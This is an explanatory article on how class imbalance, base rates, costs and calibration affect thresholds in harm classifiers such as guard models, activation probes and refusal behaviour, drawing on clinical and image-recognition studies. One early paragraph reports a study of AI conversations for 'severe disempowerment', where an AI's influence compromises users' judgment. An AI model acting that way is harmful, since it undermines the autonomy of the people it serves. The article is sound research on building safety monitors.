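# Separating Feature Learning from Decision Thresholds in Safety-Critical Classifiers

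## Background: rare harms, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In safety work there are usually two classes, harmful and harmless, and the input is a message, a conversation or an AI model's answer. The program computes a score for each input, and a high enough score triggers an action, such as sending the conversation to a reviewer or withholding the answer. Fraud detection and medical diagnosis use classifiers in the same way, and much of the research on rare classes comes from those fields and from image recognition.

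Harmful cases can be very rare. The news site heise reports in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* that OpenAI estimates about 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT messages indicate a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for potential "severe disempowerment", meaning that the AI's influence fundamentally compromises a user's own judgment. The rate varied by domain, from about one conversation in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. The share of harmful cases is called the *base rate*, or class prior, and it can differ greatly between training data and deployment traffic.

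When harmful examples are rare, developers often rebalance the training data so that these examples make up a larger share. The effect depends on which part of the classifier the rebalancing changes.

### Features, head and threshold

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, set out the parts in a form that fits most modern classifiers. An encoder turns the input *x* into a list of numbers, *z*. These are the *features*, or representation. A *head* then turns the features into a score. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum plus a constant:

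*s* = *w* · *z* + *b*

The raw score *s* is the *logit*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts it into an estimated probability of harm. With two classes, the logit is the log of the odds of harm, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, −2.2 means about 10%, and −9.2 means about 1 in 10,000. The system acts when the score is above the *threshold*.

Suppose a student and a burglar both ask how a certain lock works. If the encoder gives the two messages nearly the same features, no head or threshold will separate them. If the features differ, the head might score the burglar's message 0.3 and the student's 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss the burglar's message, but lowering it to 0.2 would fix that without any training.

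*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods for rare classes by whether they modify a model's inputs, internals or outputs. *Resampling* modifies the inputs by repeating rare examples or dropping common ones, whereas *natural sampling* draws every example with equal probability. *Reweighting* modifies the internals by multiplying the training loss on some classes, usually to make each rare example count for more. Both resampling and reweighting can alter only the head if the encoder is frozen, but when the whole network is being trained they also alter the features, because the error signal passes through the head into the encoder.

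*Post-hoc logit adjustment* adds a fixed offset, computed from the class priors, to each class's logit after training. It leaves the features and head weights unchanged, and with two classes it is equivalent to moving the threshold. A developer can also build the same offset into the training loss, which gives a *logit-adjusted loss*. Menon and colleagues expect the two methods to reach the same solution when the training problem is convex, as it is for a linear head on fixed features. Training a full neural network is not convex, so putting the offset in the loss probably leads to a different solution, with different features.

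### Ranking quality and the operating point

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. *Accuracy*, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is nearly useless for rare harms. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a model which calls everyone low-risk is 99% accurate when 1% of people have the disease. The *balanced error* averages the error rates of the classes, so the same model scores 50%, no better than random guessing. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this average gives one missed harmful case the same weight as 9,999 false alarms, which may or may not be what the operator wants.

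All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold. The recall and false-positive rate at one threshold make up the *operating point*. *Ranking quality* is how well the scores order harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The table gives invented scores for eight messages. Classifier A was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Classifier B has the same features and score order, but every logit is 2.2 higher, as it would be in the ideal case if the harmful share of the training data were raised to 50%.

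| Message | Truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 2 | harmless | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With the threshold at 0.5, A flags only message 1, so its recall is one in three and it raises no false alarms. B flags the first four messages, for full recall, a false-positive rate of one in five and a precision of three in four. Lowering A's threshold to 0.1 reproduces B's decisions exactly, even though B looks far better at 0.5. In both columns, the harmful message has the higher score in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. That fraction, 0.87, is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), the most common measure of ranking quality. Any threshold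 low enough to catch messages 3 and 4 also flags message 2, which is harmless. Catching both without that false alarm would require changing the order of the scores.

The two columns do differ in *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 10% of the traffic is harmful, A's scores can be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the messages with a score of 0.30 are harmful. B's score of 0.79 for the same messages is then far too high.

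Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They fitted logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumor was malignant, using data from 2,695 patients, 19% of whom had a malignancy. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the malignancies in the test set. Rebalancing the training data to equal class sizes raised recall to around 70%, and so did lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 0.192. ROC AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, but the rebalanced models overstated the logit by 1.3 to 1.5 on average. This is close to the 1.44 expected from the change in class proportions alone, which is the log of the ratio of benign to malignant cases in the training set.

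Guéneau and colleagues prove in general that when the features are fixed and only the class proportions change, the true log-odds move by a constant, so the order of the cases stays the same.

ROC AUC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose. Metrics computed at a single threshold can mislead too. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their harm detector, Iris, with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on user requests. At each model's default decision rule, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost equal, at 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. The scores they derived from reasoning models' verdicts cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to tighten the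 threshold without missing real violations. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly reports that letting a safety classifier reason before its verdict improved overall accuracy but cut recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. So when only a few cases can be flagged, ranking quality matters most among the highest-scoring ones.

### What a low base rate does to precision

Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful. Out of 10 million messages, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,999. Precision is therefore 950 out of 10,949, or about 8.7%. A reviewer reading the flagged messages sees more than ten harmless ones for every harmful one.

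In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *π*:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The same detector has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful, 90.6% at a base rate of 1 in 100, 48.7% at 1 in 1,000 and 8.7% at 1 in 10,000. To reach 50% precision at 1 in 10,000 with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate just under 0.01%, about a tenth of its current rate. Raising recall to 100% instead would increase precision only to 9.1%.

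Because precision depends on the base rate, precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in deployment. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixed dialect of Ukrainian and Russian, also estimates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends using a plausible range of base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. It also warns that the false-positive rate may be higher on harmless cases chosen to be tricky than on ordinary traffic. Operators can sometimes raise the effective base rate, for instance by running a fraud check only before large transfers.

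### Guard models, probes and refusals

Three kinds of system make decisions about harm in and around language models, and they differ in how much of the classifier the developer trains.

A *guard model* is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In an early example, *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a policy and a conversation and to output the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as the score. About 48% of their labeled prompts were unsafe (6,769 of 13,997). They had started from a dataset about harmlessness, so this proportion reflects how they collected the data and does not measure how often users ask for harmful things. "Natural sampling" from such a dataset is already close to balanced. Ovalle and colleagues replaced the written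 verdict with linear heads that return 14 scores, one per category of harm. They advise users to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and to choose their own threshold using a labeled sample of their conversations. In both systems, fine-tuning changes the features along with the output.

A *probe* is a much smaller classifier, trained on the internal activations of another model without changing that model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini, Google's language model, already computes the activations when it reads a prompt, so the only extra computation is running the probe. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of simply continuing the answer. The team also tested using two thresholds, where the probe classifies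 the clear cases and a full language model classifies those that score in between. The results informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini. The features that the probe uses come from the monitored model. A nonlinear probe can transform them further, but rebalancing the probe's training data cannot change the activations.

The third system is the language model's own refusal of some requests. A refusal is also a decision about harm, but there is usually no separate score to put a threshold on. According to Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, developers usually adjust the refusal rate by changing the proportion of refusals in the fine-tuning data and training again. Their method trains the model to begin each refusal with a special marker. The probability of the marker then acts as a score, and an operator can set a threshold on it without retraining. Without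 such a score, one fine-tuning run changes both the features and the tendency to refuse. *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing safety examples into fine-tuning generally made models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. A threshold shift toward refusal would have the same effect. With one of its datasets, however, a larger share of safety examples made the model less safe, which such a shift would not do.

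### The case for rebalancing, and what it might do

Developers have understandable reasons to rebalance their training data when harmful examples are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in twenty random batches of 512 messages contains a harmful one, and the network learns only from harmless text in the rest. The loss is already low if the model gives every message a tiny probability of harm. At the usual threshold of 0.5, such a model may flag nothing at all, and the developer sees a recall near zero. Rebalancing removes this symptom immediately. Labeled harmful examples are also expensive to find, so a developer who has a few thousand wants to make full use of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists the familiar drawbacks of rebalancing, which are that repeating rare examples can lead the model to memorize them and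 dropping common ones discards information.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, noted that rebalancing could improve results either by helping the network learn better features or by merely shifting its decision boundaries. To separate the two effects, they trained the features first and then fitted new heads on top. In their image-recognition tests, natural sampling produced the best features, which raises the possibility that forced balance damages them. A developer can shift the boundary after training by changing the threshold, but this cannot supply good features that the network never learned or restore ones that rebalancing has damaged.

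The cleanest evidence that rebalancing only moves the threshold comes from medical prediction. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without resampling to equal class sizes. Resampling lowered ROC AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and generally made calibration worse. But most of these models were regressions or collections of decision trees working from fixed columns such as age and blood glucose. They had no deep encoder to improve or damage, so the result transfers most directly to a simple probe on frozen activations. Training a guard model, or teaching a language model when to refuse, can also change the features, so rebalancing could improve them, damage them or only move the threshold.

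## Turning costs and base rates into a threshold after training

An operator who can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake can calculate the threshold directly, without changing the learned features, and can recalculate it the same way whenever the harms or the mix of inputs changes.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, *c*_FN the cost of missing a harmful message and *c*_FP the cost of a false alarm. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) · *c*_FP. The expected cost of letting it through is *p* · *c*_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *p* is above

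*t* = *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

The threshold *t* depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. If the two costs are equal, *t* is 0.5, the usual default. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, *t* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too.

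The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the customer is annoyed. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. A harm detector could likewise use a lower threshold for questions about weapons than for insults.

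Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticizes the cost table of a well-known dataset on German loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to the other two outcomes. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether the applicant was good or bad, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. The table includes lost profit in one place and omits it in another. Someone setting costs for a harm detector could make the same mistake by counting the reviewer's time only for false alarms, when correct flags also take time to read. With rare harms, this mistake hardly matters, since the corrected threshold is 1/1,000 instead of 1/1,001.

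An operator can check the assumed costs by working out how many false alarms the threshold would allow for each harmful message caught. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Similarly, a threshold of 0.1% means accepting up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more harmful message. If the operator finds that unacceptable, the 1,000-to-1 cost ratio overstates how much worse they consider a missed harmful message than a false alarm.

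### Correcting for the base rate

The cost formula needs the probability of harm in deployment, and a detector trained on different proportions does not supply it. Bayes' rule shows how to convert one into the other. In terms of odds, for a message *x* and a base rate *π*:

P(harmful | *x*) / P(harmless | *x*) = [P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless)] × [*π* / (1 − *π*)]

The first bracket on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often this message turns up among harmful messages than among harmless ones. The second bracket is the odds of harm before anyone has read the message. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the second term depends on the base rate. To move from the training data to deployment, one therefore subtracts the old term from the logit and adds the new one:

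*s*_deploy = *s*_train + ln[*π*_deploy / (1 − *π*_deploy)] − ln[*π*_train / (1 − *π*_train)]

Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, then runs it on traffic in which 1 message in 10,000 is harmful. The training term is ln(1) = 0 and the deployment term is ln(1/9,999) = −9.21, so the offset is −9.21. The table shows several scores with this offset applied and compares them with the threshold for a 1,000-to-1 cost ratio. It assumes that the detector was well calibrated on its training data.

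| Original score | Original logit | Corrected logit | Probability of harm in deployment | Flag at 1/1,001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −9.21 | 0.01% | no |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −7.01 | 0.09% | no |
| 0.91 | 2.31 | −6.90 | 0.10% | yes |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −4.62 | 0.98% | yes |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −2.30 | 9.1% | yes |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.00 | 50% | yes |

In this traffic, a score of 0.99 means a probability of only about 0.98%. The system should still flag the message, because that is almost ten times the threshold. The cut-off on the original score is about 0.91, or a logit of 2.30. The logit can be calculated directly by subtracting the cost term, ln(1,000) = 6.91, from the base-rate term, 9.21.

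With the default threshold of 0.5, the same detector would flag every message with more than a 0.01% chance of harm. That rule is best only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who balances the training data and keeps the default has adopted that ratio, probably without meaning to. The table also shows why operators should store logits instead of rounded scores, because the scores for messages with anything from a 1% chance of harm to near-certain harm all lie between 0.99 and 1.00.

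Neither the base rate nor the cost ratio is likely to be known precisely, and a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the cut-off. The cut-off falls from 0.91 to 0.50 if 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and rises to 0.99 if 1 in 100,000 is.

The correction goes back at least to the 1970s. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call it *prior correction* and apply it to the constant term of a logistic regression. They report that epidemiologists usually credit it to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who credit an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Elkan proves the same relation for true probabilities, whatever method a developer uses to estimate them. The correction lets a developer train before knowing the base rate, and Elkan considers a 50/50 training set reasonable then.

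Elkan also shows how to get the same decisions by changing the training data. Multiplying the number of harmless examples by *t*/(1 − *t*) makes the default threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of *t*. For the 1,000-to-1 cost ratio, this means keeping one harmless message in 1,000, which leaves about ten for each harmful one. In theory, a detector trained on that mixture with a threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the messages that the 50/50 detector flags at 0.91. But the detector trained on the new mixture has to be retrained whenever the costs change. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and calculating the decision afterwards.

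Provost's 2000 workshop abstract, *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, makes the same point in criticizing the research. Provost writes that using standard classifiers on imbalanced data without adjusting the threshold "may well be a critical mistake". Provost had seen many studies that demonstrated a problem with imbalanced data and then solved it by resampling, but most did not examine whether a correct threshold would have been enough. Provost left open whether resampling could systematically improve predictions.

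Elkan's case against rebalancing rests on two older kinds of classifier. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so changing the class proportions changes only its estimate of the base rate. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, and Elkan proves that under one splitting rule, suggested by Kearns and Mansour, the class proportions do not affect the splits. Under other rules, such as the entropy measure in the standard C4.5 program, they do, but Elkan expects the effect to be usually small. The proportions can matter much more in pruning, the later step that removes unhelpful branches. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree down to a single node that puts every case in the common class. That tree gives every case the same score, so no threshold can separate the classes.

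### What is lost by dropping harmless examples

The offset assumes that only the base rate differs between training and deployment. Within each class, the training examples must be a fair sample of what the detector will see. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients also differ in having sought medical care and found the right specialist, so a model may learn to recognize people who go to hospitals. A harm detector can have the same problem if its harmful examples come from paid testers and its harmless ones from ordinary users. It may learn the testers' writing style, which a constant offset won't fix.

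If the sampling within each class is fair, a developer can discard many harmless examples with little loss. King and Zeng's data cover 303,814 pairings of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They propose keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which epidemiologists call *case-control sampling*. They estimate that this can save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data. With equal numbers of warring and peaceful pairs, the offset would be −5.67.

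It works because most of the peaceful pairs carry very little information. In a logistic regression, each observation contributes to the precision of the estimates in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when *p*, the predicted probability of war, is near 0 or 1. Burkina Faso and St. Lucia are very unlikely to fight a war, so another year of peace between them adds almost no information. King and Zeng conclude that when collecting peaceful cases costs money, it is seldom worth having more than about two to five times as many of them as wars. When collecting them is free, one should take as many as possible.

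This advice suits a researcher who wants good estimates of a few coefficients. But the performance of a detector that must run at a very low false-positive rate depends on the few harmless messages that look most like harmful ones. Suppose the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A random sample of 5,000 harmless messages contains, on average, half a message from the most harmful-looking 0.01%. The offset corrects the average probability, but it can't make up for lookalikes missing from the training sample.

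Dropping examples also makes a model less stable. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 situations, varying the size of the training set, the number of predictors and the share of patients with the disease. When 1% of 2,500 patients had the disease, shrinking the healthy group to match left about 25 patients in each group. This *undersampling* often lowered ROC AUC, especially when the disease was rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors.

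King and Zeng show that logistic regression itself tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple case with one predictor, they give an approximate formula for this bias. When events are rare, it is about −1/(2*n*) on the logit, where *n* is the number of rare examples. With 25 harmful examples, the bias is −0.02, which is negligible beside an offset of −9.21. It shrinks as the number of distinct harmful examples grows, so duplicating existing ones doesn't reduce it.

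As an alternative to the offset, King and Zeng also consider weighting the training examples so that the classes count in their true proportions. For the 50/50 detector, the weights would be 0.0002 on harmful messages and 1.9998 on harmless ones, the opposite of the usual practice of giving rare examples more weight. Weighting is slightly less efficient than the offset if the model has the right form, but it can do better if the form is wrong and the sample is large. They prefer weighting, with some corrections, in most cases where the base rate is known.

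### Logit adjustment in neural networks

Menon and colleagues brought the offset to neural networks with many classes. Their networks had the reverse of the 50/50 detector's problem, since the training data were imbalanced and the goal was to do equally well on every class. If *f_y* is the network's logit for class *y* and *π_y* is that class's share of the training data, the adjusted network chooses the class with the highest value of

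*f_y* − *τ* log *π_y*

The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes most. The setting *τ* controls the strength of the adjustment, and *τ* = 1 gives the offset from Bayes' rule.

With *τ* = 1 and correct probabilities, this rule achieves the lowest possible balanced error. Balanced error ignores how common each class is, so the best choice is the class in which the input is most likely to occur. Menon and colleagues prove that their logit-adjusted loss also leads to this optimum given unlimited data, a property statisticians call *consistency*. Several earlier methods for rare classes lack this property even with two classes.

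At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, balanced error again implies the 9,999-to-1 cost ratio. For the 1,000-to-1 ratio, a detector trained at the natural base rate needs three quarters of the full adjustment, an offset of 6.91 instead of 9.21. Menon and colleagues note that their method could be extended to unequal costs but leave the details to later work.

They also allowed *τ* to vary because the offset is correct only if the network's probabilities are, and neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the 50/50 detector's logits are all twice as large as they should be. A score of 0.99 should then have a logit of 2.30 instead of 4.60, and after the offset the probability of harm is about 0.1% instead of 0.98%. The cut-off on the original score moves from 0.91 to 0.99. Developers can either halve the logits before applying the offset or double the offset, which is what *τ* = 2 does. Developers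 can choose *τ* by checking calibration on held-out data.

Menon and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. The table gives the balanced error in percent, averaged over five runs. *Weight normalization*, a rival method also applied after training, rescales each class's weights in the head instead of adding an offset.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
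|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Weight normalization, best setting | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, *τ* = 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best *τ* | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Logit-adjusted loss, *τ* = 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

On ImageNet-LT, the post-hoc offset lowered the error by 3.45 points and the logit-adjusted loss lowered it by 4.22, so about four fifths of the improvement was available without retraining. The share was over 90% on CIFAR-10-LT and iNaturalist but only about 60% on CIFAR-100-LT. The rest might come from better features, though the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the head's. Tuning *τ* made a large difference only on CIFAR-10-LT, where the tuned offset beat the logit-adjusted loss. The tuned results use the best possible *τ*, so a developer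 tuning on held-out data might do slightly worse.

Menon and colleagues say that their methods consistently outperform existing ones, but on ImageNet-LT tuned weight normalization did slightly better than their post-hoc offset. They point out, however, that weight normalization relies on rare classes having smaller weights, which was true when they trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum but not when they used the Adam optimizer.

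A developer should not use both the logit-adjusted loss and the post-hoc offset. A network trained with the adjusted loss already estimates what the probabilities would be if all classes were equally common, and a second adjustment distorts them. The same mistake is easy to make with resampled data. If the developer of the 50/50 detector lowers the threshold to 0.0001 because harm is rare, the system will flag nearly everything. If two engineers each subtract 9.21 from the logit without telling the other, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of one in a million.

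After training with a logit-adjusted loss, repeating the offset from the class frequencies is wrong, but a second correction can be worthwhile if it removes a bias measured in the trained network. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) found in *Prior2Posterior* that the class shares a network has effectively learned can differ from those in its training data. They estimate the learned shares by averaging the network's predicted probabilities, and use these averages in the offset. On a version of CIFAR-100-LT in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, accuracy was 47.58% with no adjustment, 52.93% with the usual offset and 53.42% with theirs. Their correction also helped some networks already trained with a logit-adjusted loss. It raised the accuracy of one such network from 80.75% to 85.77% on a more imbalanced CIFAR-10-LT, although the gains on CIFAR-100-LT were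 often less than a percentage point.

Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) also stress in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* that the theory requires calibrated probabilities. They found that networks trained with logit-adjusted losses were still poorly calibrated by default, so they trained on blends of two images and their labels, which improved both calibration and accuracy.

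### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

With two classes, a constant offset doesn't change the order of the messages, so the 50/50 detector with a cut-off of 0.91 and its corrected version with a cut-off of 0.1% flag the same messages. Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor doesn't change the order either. A detector with a separate score and threshold for each category of harm, such as Iris, amounts to several two-class detectors, so the same holds for each of its scores.

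This makes a comparison at the default threshold close to worthless. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% disease rate, the uncorrected models' median ROC AUC was never lower than that of the rebalanced models, but their median recall at a threshold of 0.5 was 0%. Someone who saw only the recall would wrongly conclude that the models had learned nothing and that rebalancing was essential.

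A fair test compares the two detectors' recall on harmful messages at the same false-alarm rate. Each detector's threshold is the score that only 0.1% of held-out harmless messages exceed, with the same messages used for both. If retraining has only shifted the logits, the two recalls will be identical. If they differ by more than chance, retraining has changed how the detector ranks the messages, through either the features or the head. The test set can have any mixture of classes, because each rate is calculated within one class, but it needs many harmless messages, since 0.1% of 10,000 is only ten.

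The models should be compared at a false-positive rate the operator would use. Andersen and colleagues found one clear case in which rebalancing improved ROC AUC, a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its ROC AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the highest-scoring cases when events are rare, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The undersampled model may well be worse for a detector that can flag only a few cases.

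### What rebalancing did to the clinical models

The rebalanced ovarian cancer models overstated the logit by about as much as the class proportions predict. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations included a rarer disease, present in 1% of patients. For that disease, the rebalanced models had a median *calibration intercept*, the constant that one must add to every logit to make the predictions right on average, of −4.5 or lower, where Bayes' rule predicts −4.6. Re-estimating the constant term on the original data brought the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03.

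The results Andersen and colleagues obtained on real patients are a harder test because they cover more flexible models. The next table compares the offset that Bayes' rule predicts with the measured intercepts. *Oversampling* repeats the rare cases, and *SMOTE* creates artificial ones by interpolating between real ones. Without rebalancing, all six models had intercepts within 0.5 of zero.

| Prediction task and model | Share of events | Predicted offset | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
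|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Survival in sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees (XGBoost) | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, automated mix of models (AutoGluon) | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
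| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The prediction is very good for undersampling, which leaves fewer cases in each class, all of them real. It fails for oversampling in the last two rows and for SMOTE in the last four, probably because a flexible model can memorize repeated cases, so it gives those very confident scores while its scores on new cases shift much less. Interpolation also changes what the rare class looks like. In the fifth row, SMOTE also cut ROC AUC from 0.84 to 0.73. A developer who has oversampled should therefore measure the correction on held-out data with natural proportions instead of trusting the formula.

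A constant also can't repair predictions that are too extreme in both directions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found such predictions after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration did not fully undo the damage from rebalancing. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* reports that uncorrected models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, and proposes a formula for correcting them.

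Poor calibration matters in practice when doctors choose a threshold from costs. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the *net benefit* of their ovarian cancer models, which is the number of correctly treated patients minus the number of unnecessary treatments, weighted by the costs that the threshold implies. At thresholds of 30% and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, which means that doctors would have done better to treat nobody than to follow the models.

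Reweighting the loss has much the same effect as resampling in a simple model. Guéneau and colleagues found that a logistic regression with equal total weight on both classes behaves like an unweighted one with a different constant term. When the features in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, the base rate appears only in the constant term of the true log-odds. They argued informally that a fitted model should behave the same way, and confirmed it in a simulation. The reweighted model's scores were close to those obtained by keeping the original coefficients and changing the constant. This evidence is weaker than a proof and applies to a linear model of roughly the right form on fixed features. If a straight line fits the data badly, changing the class weights can also tilt the line, because the fit then loses accuracy in different places.

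In another of the paper's simulations, the rare class's share of the training data ranged from 3% to 50%, and ranking quality stayed almost the same. Adding artificial examples only in chosen places, such as near the boundary between the classes, did change the ranking. This changes the distribution within a class, so a constant offset no longer describes the effect.

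## Choosing how to sample while the features are learned

Suppose a developer has 5 million messages, of which 500 are harmful. With natural sampling, the network trains on each message about once per pass through the data. If the developer draws harmful messages half the time, the network trains on each harmful message about 5,000 times per pass and each harmless one about once every two passes. Repeating a few hundred messages this often could damage the features.

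*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out that rebalancing the whole network can change the decision boundary as well as the features, so final accuracy doesn't show whether the features have suffered. To isolate the features, researchers train one copy of the network with each sampling scheme, freeze the encoders and discard the heads. They then fit a new head on each encoder, using the same data and method each time. Any difference in the results beyond random variation must come from the features.

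### The experiments on ImageNet-LT

Kang and colleagues used three image datasets in which some classes have far more examples than others. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and Places-LT has 365 kinds of scene with 5 to 4,980. Both are subsets of larger datasets. The third, iNaturalist 2018, covers 8,142 species and is naturally uneven. The test sets give every class equal weight.

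They compared four sampling schemes. In three of them, the chance of drawing a class with *n* training images is proportional to *n*^*q*:

- *Natural sampling* (*q* = 1) draws classes in proportion to their size.
- *Class-balanced sampling* (*q* = 0) draws every class equally often.
- *Square-root sampling* (*q* = 1/2) lies in between. If 1 message in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise the harmful share of the draws to about 1%.
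- *Progressively balanced sampling* starts out natural and moves steadily to class-balanced by the end of training.

They also tried three main ways of rebalancing the head on frozen features. One was to train a new linear head for ten passes with class-balanced sampling. Another was to average each class's features and assign each test image to the class with the nearest average. The third was weight normalization, which Menon and colleagues later compared with their offset.

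The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT in percent. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20.

| Sampling for the features | Head | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | trained jointly | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced | trained jointly | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Square-root | trained jointly | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
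| Progressively balanced | trained jointly | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural | retrained, class-balanced | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

When the features and head are trained together, natural sampling ranks last. But once Kang and colleagues had rebalanced the heads, the features from natural sampling gave the best accuracy overall and on medium and rare classes, though not on common ones. Most of the improvement didn't require retraining the head, since weight normalization reached 49.4% and the nearest-average method 47.3%.

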